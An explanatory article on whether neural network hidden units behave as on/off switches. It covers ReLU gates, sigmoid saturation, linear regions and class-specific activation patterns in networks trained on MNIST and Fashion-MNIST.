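# Do hidden units act as on/off switches? ReLU gates, thresholded sigmoid units and what binary activation patterns show

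## What does it mean to call a hidden unit a switch?

Researchers often describe the units inside neural networks as switches, each on for some inputs and off for others. This was literally true of the first artificial neurons, but people now also apply the description to two later kinds of unit that fit it less well. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for some inputs and a positive number for the rest, while the sigmoid unit always outputs a number strictly between 0 and 1. People use "switch" in at least three senses, and whether the word fits depends on which one they mean.

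### Units, layers and training

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, and its smallest working part is the unit, which some authors call a neuron or a node. A unit takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, written z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

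The unit then applies a fixed activation function to z and outputs the result, called its activation value. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1.5, and bias 0.4 has a pre-activation of 1 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. A ReLU unit would then output 0, and a sigmoid unit would output 0.475. Raising the bias to 0.6 increases z to 0.1, which turns the ReLU unit on.

In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron, each unit receives the activation values of all the units in the previous layer. The first layer of units reads the raw data, the last produces one score for each class, and the layers before the last are the hidden layers. No connection skips a layer, so a layer's activation values completely determine everything that happens in later layers, as Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) point out in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*. The activation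 function must be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and a twenty-layer network with linear activations could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

Training sets the weights. They start at random values, and a loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. Gradient descent then changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

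Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice the derivative is an average over a small random batch of examples. Pretorius (2020) used batches of 64 images in *Activation functions in deep neural networks*, a dissertation that compares ReLU with sigmoid networks.

Back-propagation, the procedure that computes these derivatives, applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. For a weight that feeds a hidden unit, the derivative is the product of the activation coming in along that weight, the slope of the unit's activation function at its current z, and a sum of the error from the layers ahead. That sum includes the slopes of the later units. An activation function therefore affects both the network's answer, through its value, and how the network learns from the error, through its slope. If a unit's slope is zero for a certain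 image, that image contributes nothing to the update of the weights feeding the unit.

### The image sets

Most of the experiments on this question use small image-classification tasks with ten classes each, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder set in the same format, with 7,000 pictures of each of ten kinds of fashion product. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, including 10,000 for testing. Its classes are airplanes, automobiles, ships, trucks and six kinds of animal.

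A fully connected network reads an image as a flat list of numbers, 784 for the greyscale sets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A first hidden layer of 200 units therefore has 156,800 weights on MNIST. Pretorius trained networks with two to eight layers of 200 or 800 units on all three sets, holding back 5,000 training images to choose settings such as the learning rate. His ReLU networks correctly classified between 98.5% and 99% of the held-back MNIST images and about 90% of those from Fashion-MNIST. Davel and colleagues used the two greyscale sets, mostly with 100 units per layer and up to ten hidden layers.

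This setting is deliberately simple. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared filters, do better on all of these tasks, and Davel and colleagues also left out common refinements such as dropout and batch normalisation to make the basic mechanism of learning easier to see. A regularity found in these simple networks may therefore not hold in larger and more elaborate ones.

### From the step function to the ReLU

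McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that the activity of a neuron is "all-or-none". Their neuron fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at the same time and no inhibitory connection is active. Because a neuron either fires or does not, they could treat each neuron as a proposition and a net of neurons as a formula of logic.

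In present-day notation, the all-or-none neuron applies a step function, which equals 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The bias takes the place of the neuron's threshold. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and weights of 1, such a unit computes "and" if the bias is −1.5, or "or" if the bias is −0.5. This calculus has no equivalent of training, and it explicitly assumes that the structure of the net stays fixed.

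Gradient descent cannot train a step unit. The function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope is zero wherever it has a slope at all, and back-propagation multiplies every error signal by that zero. When interest turned to gradient-based learning, the sigmoid was a natural replacement, according to the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, because it is a smooth approximation to the step:

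σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid's graph is a stretched S that rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0, falls to about 0.045 at z = 3 and is below 0.007 at z = 5. A unit whose pre-activation z is in one of the nearly flat stretches is saturated, and the weights feeding it barely change during training. Even unsaturated units weaken the error signal. Across eight layers, the sigmoid slopes alone multiply to at most 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015. Unless large weights compensate, the early layers learn very slowly, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem.

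The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, is the sigmoid curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is steeper in the middle, with a slope of 1 at z = 0, and saturates sooner, with a slope of about 0.01 at z = 3. Unlike the sigmoid, it gives a negative output for a negative z.

The ReLU function, max(0, z), is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight pieces. It is flat to the left of zero, where its slope is 0, and diagonal to the right, where its slope is 1. It has no slope at z = 0, but the usual convention is to use 0 there. When an error signal passes back through eight ReLU units that are all on, the product of their slopes is 1, so the activation functions do not shrink it. A ReLU unit that is off blocks the signal completely, whereas a sigmoid unit at z = −3 still lets about a twentieth of it through.

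The table gives outputs and slopes at four pre-activations, two of them far from zero and two close to it.

| | z = −3 | z = −0.1 | z = 0.1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, output | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |
| ReLU, slope | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, output | 0.047 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.953 |
| Sigmoid, slope | 0.045 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.045 |

The slope of ReLU is the old step function, so the all-or-none neuron remains in a ReLU network as the derivative. The sigmoid resembles a step only in the outer columns. Its output rises by 0.05 between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, where the step jumps from 0 to 1.

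The on/off distinction is even less clear for newer activation functions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from a random switch that multiplies z by 1 with probability Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and by 0 otherwise. A strongly positive z nearly always gets through and a strongly negative one almost never does. The GELU is the average result, zΦ(z). The SiLU, zσ(z), is similar but uses the sigmoid instead of Φ. *Three Decades of Activations*, a 2024 survey of 400 activation functions, gives zσ(1.702z) as a workable approximation to the GELU. The GELU and SiLU curves both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and both dip slightly below zero for negative z. At z = −0.1, the GELU's output is about −0.046.

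The textbook chapter still calls ReLU the most popular choice, but Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Sign Code* that modern networks rarely use it. They add that the mathematics of ReLU networks relies on straight pieces, which SiLU, GELU and tanh lack. Any account of units as switches that depends on those pieces therefore applies to a smaller share of networks than it once did.

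### Three claims in one word

Calling a unit a switch may mean that its output takes only two values. A step function fits this definition, but ReLU and sigmoid units do not. A ReLU unit can output zero or any positive number, and a sigmoid unit can output any number strictly between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit can come close to two values when it saturates. If its pre-activation z is above 5 or below −5, its output is within 0.007 of 1 or 0, and rounding it would change little. The sigmoid formula does not guarantee that pre-activations fall in that range, so one has to examine trained networks to see whether training puts them there.

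A second meaning is that the unit either blocks its input or lets it pass. An ordinary light switch works this way: it settles whether current flows and leaves the strength of the current to the rest of the circuit. For ReLU this is exact. Davel and colleagues write the function as

ReLU(z) = z · T(z), where T(z) = 1 if z > 0 and T(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0

and the factor T(z) is a gate in the strict sense, a 0 or a 1 that multiplies the pre-activation. (What the gate blocks or passes is the weighted sum z, and not the image or any single input to the unit.) With all the gates of a network held fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, which is why ReLU networks divide their inputs into linear regions.

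The sigmoid can't be read as a gate multiplying its input. σ(z) can be written as z times a factor, but that factor is −4.75 at z = −0.1, 5.25 at z = 0.1 and 0.32 at z = 3, and none of these is a gate. A sigmoid unit also doesn't block its signal when its output is low. At z = −3 it still sends 0.047 to the next layer, where a weight of 20 would turn that into a pre-activation contribution of nearly 1. SiLU and GELU fall in between. They multiply z by a factor between 0 and 1, but the factor changes gradually, more like a dimmer than a switch. Hendrycks and Gimpel make the same distinction when they write that ReLU gates its input by sign while the GELU weights it.

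People who call units switches may also mean that the on/off bit carries most of the information that matters for the task. This can be tested by recording only whether each unit's activation value is above a threshold, then measuring how accurately the images can still be classified. The natural threshold for ReLU is 0. For sigmoid units, Davel and colleagues used 0.5, the output at z = 0. The result depends on the trained weights and the images, so it cannot be determined from the activation function alone.

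Whether a unit acts as a gate and whether its on/off bit is informative are separate questions, as two hypothetical units show. Suppose a ReLU unit has a pre-activation near 5 for every picture of trousers and near 1 for every picture of a coat. It gates exactly, but it is on for both garments, so only its magnitude helps tell them apart. Now suppose a sigmoid unit outputs 0.52 for all trousers and 0.48 for all coats. It never comes near saturation and blocks nothing, yet thresholding its output at 0.5 separates the two garments without error.

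So the claim about information is empirical, and experimenters have tested it in more than one way. Davel and colleagues separate what they call the discrete system (the on/off states) from the continuous system (the pre-activation values) and measure how well each can classify images without the other. Göring and colleagues compare signs with magnitudes. They also caution that a network can contain information it doesn't use, which applies to any such measurement. An outside classifier might predict the correct class from the bits of a hidden layer even if the network's later layers relied on the magnitudes. To learn what the network relies on, an experimenter has to corrupt the bits or the magnitudes inside it and see which change ruins its answers.

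## In what exact sense is a ReLU unit on or off?

A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation z is positive, which is when the gate T(z) in ReLU(z) = z · T(z) equals 1. Sources disagree only about z = 0. Davel and colleagues count a unit at zero as off, while *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) counts it as on. The unit outputs 0 either way, so the choice doesn't affect what the network computes. In the examples below, a unit at zero is off.

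### Two units, two patterns

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Where x₁ > x₂, only the first unit is on, so the activation pattern is (1, 0) and y = x₁ − x₂. Where x₂ > x₁, only the second is on, so the pattern is (0, 1) and y = x₂ − x₁. The units are never on together, because their pre-activations are negatives of each other. Both are off only on the line x₁ = x₂, where y = 0.

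| Input (x₁, x₂) | First unit's output | Second unit's output | Pattern | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

The inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1) share a pattern but have different outputs. The pattern determines which formula applies, but we still need the input to compute the output. We also can't infer the pattern from the output, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) have opposite patterns and the same output.

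Each of the two formulas is affine, meaning it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (here 0). The whole network computes |x₁ − x₂|, which isn't affine. All of its nonlinearity comes from the change of activation pattern at the line x₁ = x₂.

### Fixing every gate

The same thing happens in a network of any depth. Sudjianto and colleagues write the gates of a layer as a matrix D with the units' bits along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a list of pre-activations by D keeps the entries of the units that are on and replaces the rest with 0. If W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and biases of the first layer, that layer's activation values are D₁(W₁x + b₁). A network with two hidden layers then computes

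f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

When D₁ and D₂ are fixed, both brackets contain only constants, so f is an affine function of x. Deleting the units that are off would leave this formula unchanged. But D₁ and D₂ depend on x, so a different input may give a different affine function. For any single image, we can write down the exact linear classifier that the network applies to it, which makes proofs about ReLU networks possible.

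One can also expand the formula down to individual weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, follow every path that starts at one input, goes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. In a network without biases, the output is a sum over all of these paths:

output = Σ over paths (input at the start) × (product of the weights) × (product of the gates)

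A path is active if every unit on it is on. If any unit is off, the product of the gates is 0 and the path contributes nothing. In the small example at (3, 1), the two active paths run through the first unit and contribute 3 × 1 and 1 × (−1), which add up to 2.

### Linear regions

The inputs that share one activation pattern form a linear region. The small example has two, one on each side of the line x₁ = x₂. Linear regions are always convex, meaning that if two inputs have the same pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these sets activation regions and uses "linear region" for a connected area on which the network's affine function stays the same. Several activation regions can merge into one linear region in this second sense, for instance when a whole layer is off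 and the output no longer depends on the input. For typical weights, the number of activation regions is very close to the number of linear regions.

Depth makes the regions more intricate. A first-layer unit has a straight boundary between on and off. A second-layer unit's boundary is straight within each first-layer region but can bend where it crosses into another, because the unit receives a different affine function of the input there.

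Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. The first layer divides a square of inputs into four parts. Where both first-layer units are off, the second layer receives the same values for every input, so that part remains one region. The second layer cuts the part where both first-layer units are on into 11 regions and each of the other two parts into 5. That makes 22 regions, though six on/off units allow 64 patterns.

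So many patterns are missing because of the weights. Suppose only the first of the two first-layer units is on, with activation value t. The pre-activations in the second layer are then t − 0.3, t/2 − 0.3, t/3 − 0.3 and t/4 − 0.3. As t grows, the second-layer units turn on in order, when t passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The third can't be on while the first is off, so no input in this part of the square produces the second-layer pattern (0, 0, 1, 1).

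### How many regions there could be, and how many there are

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, since N bits have 2ᴺ combinations. This bound is loose. With a single hidden layer and two inputs, each unit's on/off boundary is a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For 96 units, that is 4,657 pieces, compared with about 8 × 10²⁸ for 2⁹⁶.

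Deep networks can do much better by folding. The small example is itself a fold. It gives (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same output, as if someone had folded the plane along x₁ = x₂ and laid one half on the other. A later layer that sees only this output must treat both halves alike, so any boundary it draws appears twice in the original plane. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, stack such folds layer upon layer, and the number of copies multiplies each time. If n₀ is the number of inputs and each of L layers has n units, with n at least n₀, their construction gives at least

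⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × (number of regions that n units can cut in one layer)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The count grows exponentially with the number of layers. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the formula yields 16⁴ × 529, or 34,668,544 regions.

These weights were chosen for the purpose. Hanin and Rolnick instead estimated that a network with N units and two inputs has about N²/2 regions when its weights are random, as they are before training. This estimate doesn't depend on how the units are spread over layers.

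| 96 hidden units, two inputs | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| Ceiling from counting bits | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Folding construction, three layers of 32 | at least 34,668,544 |
| Maximum for a single layer | 4,657 |
| Estimate for random weights, any depth | 4,608 |

Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins only where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. Within each region of the earlier layers, a pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero there at most once, and a layer of n units splits each existing piece of the line into at most n + 1 pieces. Three layers of 32 units could therefore produce up to 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 pieces, a bound that *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves in general form. To come near this bound, units in later layers would have to turn on and off many times along the line, which would require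 pre-activations with either very steep swings or small swings lined up precisely with zero. Random weights rarely produce either, so a typical unit's pre-activation crosses zero about once and the line has about as many regions as the network has units, or roughly 96.

Experiments have found little sign that training arranges the weights into folds, though no theorem rules this out. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST to 95–98% test accuracy and counted the regions along lines from the origin through training images. The count started close to the number of units, dipped early in training and then recovered, always staying within a small factor of its starting value. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) obtained closely similar results over 100 epochs (passes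 through the training data).

An easy task might not need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried to increase the number. In one experiment, they gave random labels to some of the MNIST images, which a network can only memorise. In another, a network with three layers of 32 units had to memorise random points in a plane. The number of regions rose only slightly with the amount to memorise, and different learning rates and starting weights made little difference. Training essentially failed when the network had the most points to memorise.

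Qi and colleagues listed every region of small networks within a bounded set of inputs. As they made a random-label task harder, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions, and in the hardest cases this drop often coincided with a failure to separate the classes at all. So a low count can mean either that a task needed few regions or that training failed.

The folding construction is also fragile. Hanin and Rolnick took a network that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases wiped out most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that any network keeps its regions under a small enough change of the weights, so a random draw has some chance of producing a highly folded network. The two findings are compatible, since that chance may be tiny.

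These counts may not carry over to images. For two inputs, the estimate of N²/2 is a severe limit, but an MNIST image has 784 inputs, and when a network has no more units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives only the old ceiling of 2ᴺ. On MNIST, they counted regions along lines and across flat two-dimensional slices. In the full space of images, a trained network may still have an enormous number of patterns available, though most of them may matter little. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which many regions of trained networks had affine functions similar to those of nearby regions, so a raw count overstates how nonlinear the network is. For networks with one hidden layer, *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the number of patterns in use after training can be far smaller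 than even an estimate proportional to the number of units.

### Which inputs train a unit

The gate also controls learning. Davel and colleagues show this by rewriting the usual back-propagation formula for ReLU networks. Let w be the weight from unit k in one layer to unit j in the next, and let a_k be the activation value of unit k. For a single training input, gradient descent changes the weight by

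Δw = −η · a_k · β_j

where η is the learning rate and β_j is the derivative of the error E with respect to the pre-activation z_j. In other words, β_j measures how much the error would change if z_j rose slightly.

Back-propagation gets β_j from the β values of the next layer:

β_j = α_j · Σₙ w_nj · β_n

Here α_j is the slope of unit j's activation function, n runs over the units of the next layer, and w_nj is the weight from j to n. The recursion stops at the output units, where β is the slope of the unit's activation function times the derivative of the error with respect to the unit's output.

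Now replace each β_n on the right with its own formula, and keep going until only output units remain. The nested sums turn into one long sum with a term for every path from unit j to an output:

β_j = Σ over paths (product of the slopes) × (product of the weights) × (error derivative at the end)

Nobody would compute this sum directly, because a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 100⁹ × 10 = 10¹⁹ such paths from each first-layer unit. The sum is useful for showing what happens when the activation function is ReLU. The slope of a ReLU unit is T(z), so the product of the slopes along a path is 1 if every hidden unit from j onward is on and 0 if any of them is off, which leaves only the active paths in the sum.

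The error derivative has a simple form too. With a squared-error loss and linear output units, it is the output minus its target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (The combination of softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, which is common in classifiers, leads to the same difference.) Putting the pieces together and adding up over a batch of inputs gives

Δw = η · Σ over inputs s in S [ a_k · Σ over active paths (product of the weights) × (target − output) ]

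The set S contains the inputs for which units j and k are both on. The activation value, active paths, target and output in the square brackets are those for input s.

Suppose that j is in the last hidden layer and has outgoing weights of 2 to output A and −1 to output B. For some image of class A, unit k has an activation of 0.5, output A is 0.6 and output B is 0.3. The gaps between target and output are 0.4 and −0.3. If j is on, two paths are active and training on the image changes the weight from k to j by η × 0.5 × (2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.3)) = 0.55η. If j is off, no paths are active and the change is 0, however large the gaps are.

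Only the inputs for which a unit is on can change its incoming weights. In the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1) could train only the first unit, and (1, 3) only the second. Davel and colleagues therefore describe the T values as switches that select the samples for each weight update. Each unit has its own training set, which shifts as the weights change. Experiments are needed to determine whether those sets correspond to the classes.

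Even when a unit is on, an input has no effect on the unit's incoming weights if every path onward from it is blocked or if the outputs already match their targets. The bits determine only which inputs and paths take part. How far a weight moves depends on the activation value a_k, the weights along the paths and the remaining error, all of which are continuous.

### Where the likeness to a switch ends

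A ReLU unit's output changes continuously at z = 0, whereas an electric switch jumps between off and on. The output is 0 at z = 0 and 0.001 at z = 0.001, and only the slope jumps. A whole network's output is also continuous at the border between two linear regions, because the two affine functions agree there. In the small example, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both equal 0 on the border x₁ = x₂.

Inputs tend to lie very close to a border. In the MNIST networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained, the average distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, which is between 0.004 and 0.016 for N = 96 units. A tiny change to an image can therefore flip some unit's bit, but the flip itself hardly changes the answer because the output is continuous.

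Unlike a switch, a ReLU unit that is on also has no upper limit to its output, and the size of that output is partly arbitrary. For any positive factor c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z)

so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the network's function exactly as it was. With c = 10 for the first unit, the small example becomes

y = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂)/10 + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

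At (3, 1) the first unit now outputs 20 instead of 2, and y is still 2. The bit hasn't changed either, since 10z is positive exactly when z is. A sigmoid unit can't be rescaled this way. At z = 0.1 it outputs 0.525, and multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 raises this to 0.731. No single rescaling of the outgoing weights can undo the change for all inputs.

A ReLU unit with an activation of 20 therefore isn't necessarily more active, in any useful sense, than one with an activation of 2. Magnitudes still have meaning, though. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the ratio of its outputs at two inputs, so the first unit's output is 1.5 times as large at (4, 1) as at (3, 1), whatever the factor. Dividing |z| by how steeply z changes with the input also cancels the factor, and Hanin and Rolnick calculate the distance to a border this way.

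The rescaled network computes the same function but learns differently. The outgoing weights are factors in the product along every active path, so making them ten times smaller also makes the gradient descent steps on the incoming weights ten times smaller, even though those weights are now ten times larger. After one training step, the two networks will generally compute different functions.

### Patterns that keep switching

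During training, a unit's state for a given input can change because the weights change. Lakshminarayanan and Singh divide training into stretches separated by switching instants. Within a stretch, the weights move but every unit keeps the same state for every training input. At a switching instant, at least one unit changes state for at least one input. One might expect these changes to die out once the network classifies everything correctly.

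Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analyse a case where they don't. Their network is a close relative of the small example:

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

The network must give a positive output at x = −1 and x = 1 and a negative output at x = 0, which no affine function can do. Every solution has |w| > |b|, so exactly one unit is on at x = −1 and exactly one at x = 1. At x = 0, both units are on if the bias b is positive, and both are off if b ≤ 0.

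When the bias b is above zero, the middle point has active paths and pushes b down, because its output should be negative. Late in training, it pushes about three times as strongly as the end points push b up. Once b is zero or negative, the middle point has no active path, so it no longer affects b and the end points push b up again. As a result, b fluctuates around zero, and the middle point's pattern switches between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Nguyen and colleagues prove that b tends to zero under a constant learning rate, as long as |w| stays above |b|, and that the loss also tends to zero. The flips therefore affect the output less and less, and the network keeps improving while they continue.

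They observed similar behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units that learned to tell the MNIST digits 3 and 5 apart. Near the end of training, the activation patterns of some images were still changing, whether the output weights were trained or fixed. Their proofs for the full course of training cover only one-dimensional inputs and two units with fixed output weights, so they don't establish how common these late changes are in larger networks.

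Across 30 runs on the digits, 23 networks fitted the training data. The other seven ended training with every hidden unit off. Such a network can't recover by gradient descent because, with no active path, no image can change a hidden unit's incoming weights.

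## Do the on/off states of trained ReLU units separate the classes?

Gradient descent adjusts a ReLU unit's incoming weights using only the images that turn the unit on. If those images come mostly from certain classes, the unit's on/off state helps identify an image's class. Davel and colleagues looked for this pattern in an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each. Before and after training, they calculated the share of each digit's images that turned on each unit, and they compared the two sets of 10,000 shares.

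Labels have not influenced the weights of an untrained network, so if one of its units is on for more 3s than 7s, the difference must come from the shapes of the digits. After training, a unit in the late layers is on for almost all images of some digits and almost none of the others. The early layers are less consistent, with units that are on for some images of a digit and off for the rest.

These shares describe one unit at a time, which can make a layer look more consistent than it is. Suppose each of 100 units is in its usual state for 99% of the 3s, and the units deviate independently. All 100 are then in their usual state for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the 3s. One has to count whole activation patterns to find out whether the images of a class share one.

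### Counting the patterns within a class

Davel and colleagues counted them with a measure called perplexity. Take all the images of one class, record a layer's activation pattern for each, and let pᵢ be the share of images that have pattern i. The entropy of the patterns, in bits, and the perplexity are

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

perplexity = 2^H

Perplexity is an effective number of patterns. A class with k equally common patterns has a perplexity of k, and rare patterns add little. If 1,000 images split 900 to 100 between two patterns, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits and the perplexity is 2^0.469, or about 1.38.

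| Patterns among 1,000 images of one class | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All images share one pattern | 0 | 1 |
| 900 share one pattern, 100 share another | 0.469 | 1.38 |
| 500 share one pattern, 500 share another | 1 | 2 |
| 900 share one pattern, 100 have a pattern each | 1.13 | 2.19 |
| Every image has its own pattern | 9.97 | 1,000 |

The perplexity, averaged over the classes, was near 1,000 in the first two layers and near 1 in the late ones. So images of the same digit start out with almost as many patterns as there are images and end up with practically the same one. Perplexity can't exceed the number of images, so we can't infer from a value at that limit how many patterns a larger sample would produce.

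Davel and colleagues repeated the measurement on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, first with one to ten layers of 100 units and then with ten layers of 20 to 200 units. In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, a follow-up from the same research group, Mouton and Davel (2022) report that the change from nearly unique patterns to class-specific ones held across many architectures and both image sets.

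The follow-up shows in more detail how depth and width matter. Mouton and Davel trained networks with one to ten hidden layers until they classified all 55,000 training images correctly, then counted the distinct patterns in each layer. When the layers had 100 units, nearly every image had its own pattern in the first layer, however deep the network was. The number of patterns fell sharply in the next layers, and in the last few layers of the deeper networks each class had only one or two.

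A network with a single hidden layer therefore never reaches the stage at which the images in a class share a pattern. The ten MNIST networks with 100 units per layer all scored between 97.8% and 98.2% on test images. The shallow ones did about as well as the deep ones, so good accuracy on this task doesn't depend on collapsing each class to a single pattern, as deep networks do.

Narrow layers began with far fewer distinct patterns. Twenty units allow 2²⁰ patterns, over a million, which is more than enough to give each of the 55,000 images its own. As with linear regions, the weights and the images left most of the possible patterns unused.

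### Patterns that two classes share

Every class can have a low perplexity even if the patterns do not separate the classes. If every unit in a layer were off for every image, each class would have a perplexity of exactly 1, but all the classes would share the same pattern. To check whether different classes have different patterns, Mouton and Davel counted the patterns that occur in more than one class.

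| Networks, one to ten hidden layers | Test accuracy | Patterns shared between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 units per layer | 97.8–98.2% | None in any layer |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 units per layer | 88.0–89.1% | A few in the first layer, almost none from the third on |
| MNIST, 20 units per layer | 94.6–96.1% | Many in the first layer, very few in the last |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40 units per layer | 85.2–86.7% | A similar fall |

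The patterns shared between classes often involved odd-looking images. In the fifth layer of a ten-layer MNIST network with 20 units per layer, four unusual 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 of the 3s. In the corresponding Fashion-MNIST network, with 40 units per layer, one image of a shirt had the same pattern as 2,189 images of trousers.

The network classified all its training images correctly, including the four 5s that had the same on/off states in the fifth layer as the 3s. Everything the later layers receive comes from the fifth layer, so the network must have used the magnitudes of the activations there to tell these 5s from the 3s. For the vast majority of 3s and 5s, the on/off pattern may have been enough.

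Shared patterns also limit attempts to turn patterns into exact rules. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, collect the on/off patterns that occur in each class and describe each collection by a set of polynomial equations. According to their main theorem, a network assigns an input to a class exactly when the input's pattern satisfies the equations for that class. The proof assumes that no pattern belongs to two classes, which is false in the narrow networks above. The rules are also hard to apply to new images, because where nearly every training image has its own pattern, a new image will usually have one that is not in any class's collection.

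Mouton and Davel's counts cover only training images. Their Fashion-MNIST networks misclassified at least 10.9% of the test images, so in a layer where patterns and predictions correspond, some test images must lack the pattern of their true class. These images may instead have a pattern typical of the wrong class.

If all images of a class share an on/off pattern that no other class has, the pattern identifies the class but nothing else about the image. It can't distinguish a slanted 7 from an upright one, or a clear 7 from one that the network nearly classified as a 1. Any such differences that remain in the layer are in the magnitudes of the active units' outputs.

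The fall in perplexity may also be limited to networks without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. In *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021) measured the entropy of activation patterns in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, including some with skip connections, called residual networks. The residual networks ended training with entropy close to its maximum in their last block of layers, while the networks without skip connections ended with lower entropy in their late layers.

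If late layers used ten equally common patterns, one for each class, the entropy would be only 3.3 bits. The maximum in that last block is over 15 bits, which rules out such a simple code. The patterns could still carry class information, because Hartmann and colleagues did not measure each class separately, and their patterns record which filters are on at one position in an image. Different parts of the same image can therefore have different patterns.

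### Classifying images from a single layer

Looking up whole patterns works poorly in early layers, where new images produce patterns not seen before. Davel and colleagues instead treated each unit as a small classifier and combined the predictions of all the units in a layer. They built three versions, which differ in what each unit contributes.

The discrete version uses only the on/off state and estimates the probabilities by counting. In an example from Davel and colleagues, a unit is on for 85.4% of the images of class 1, 43.2% of class 2 and 10.5% of class 3. If these were the only classes and were equally common, the counts would imply the following probabilities.

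| State of the unit | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Off | 9% | 35% | 56% |

An off unit is therefore informative too. When this unit is off, class 3 is the best guess, even though the unit passes nothing to the next layer.

The continuous version uses the pre-activation z. For each class, it estimates how common each value of z is among the training images by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed value and adds up the bumps to form a smooth curve. If the curves for three equally common classes have heights 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 at a new image's z, its probabilities of belonging to them are 60%, 20% and 20%.

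The combined version uses the continuous estimate when the unit is on and the discrete estimate when it is off.

To classify an image from a layer, one multiplies the units' estimates for each class and picks the class with the largest product. Suppose the unit in the table is on for an image, and a second unit gives the three classes probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The products are about 0.12, 0.16 and 0.02, so the method picks class 2, even though the first unit's estimate was highest for class 1. For a layer of 100 units, each class's product has 100 factors.

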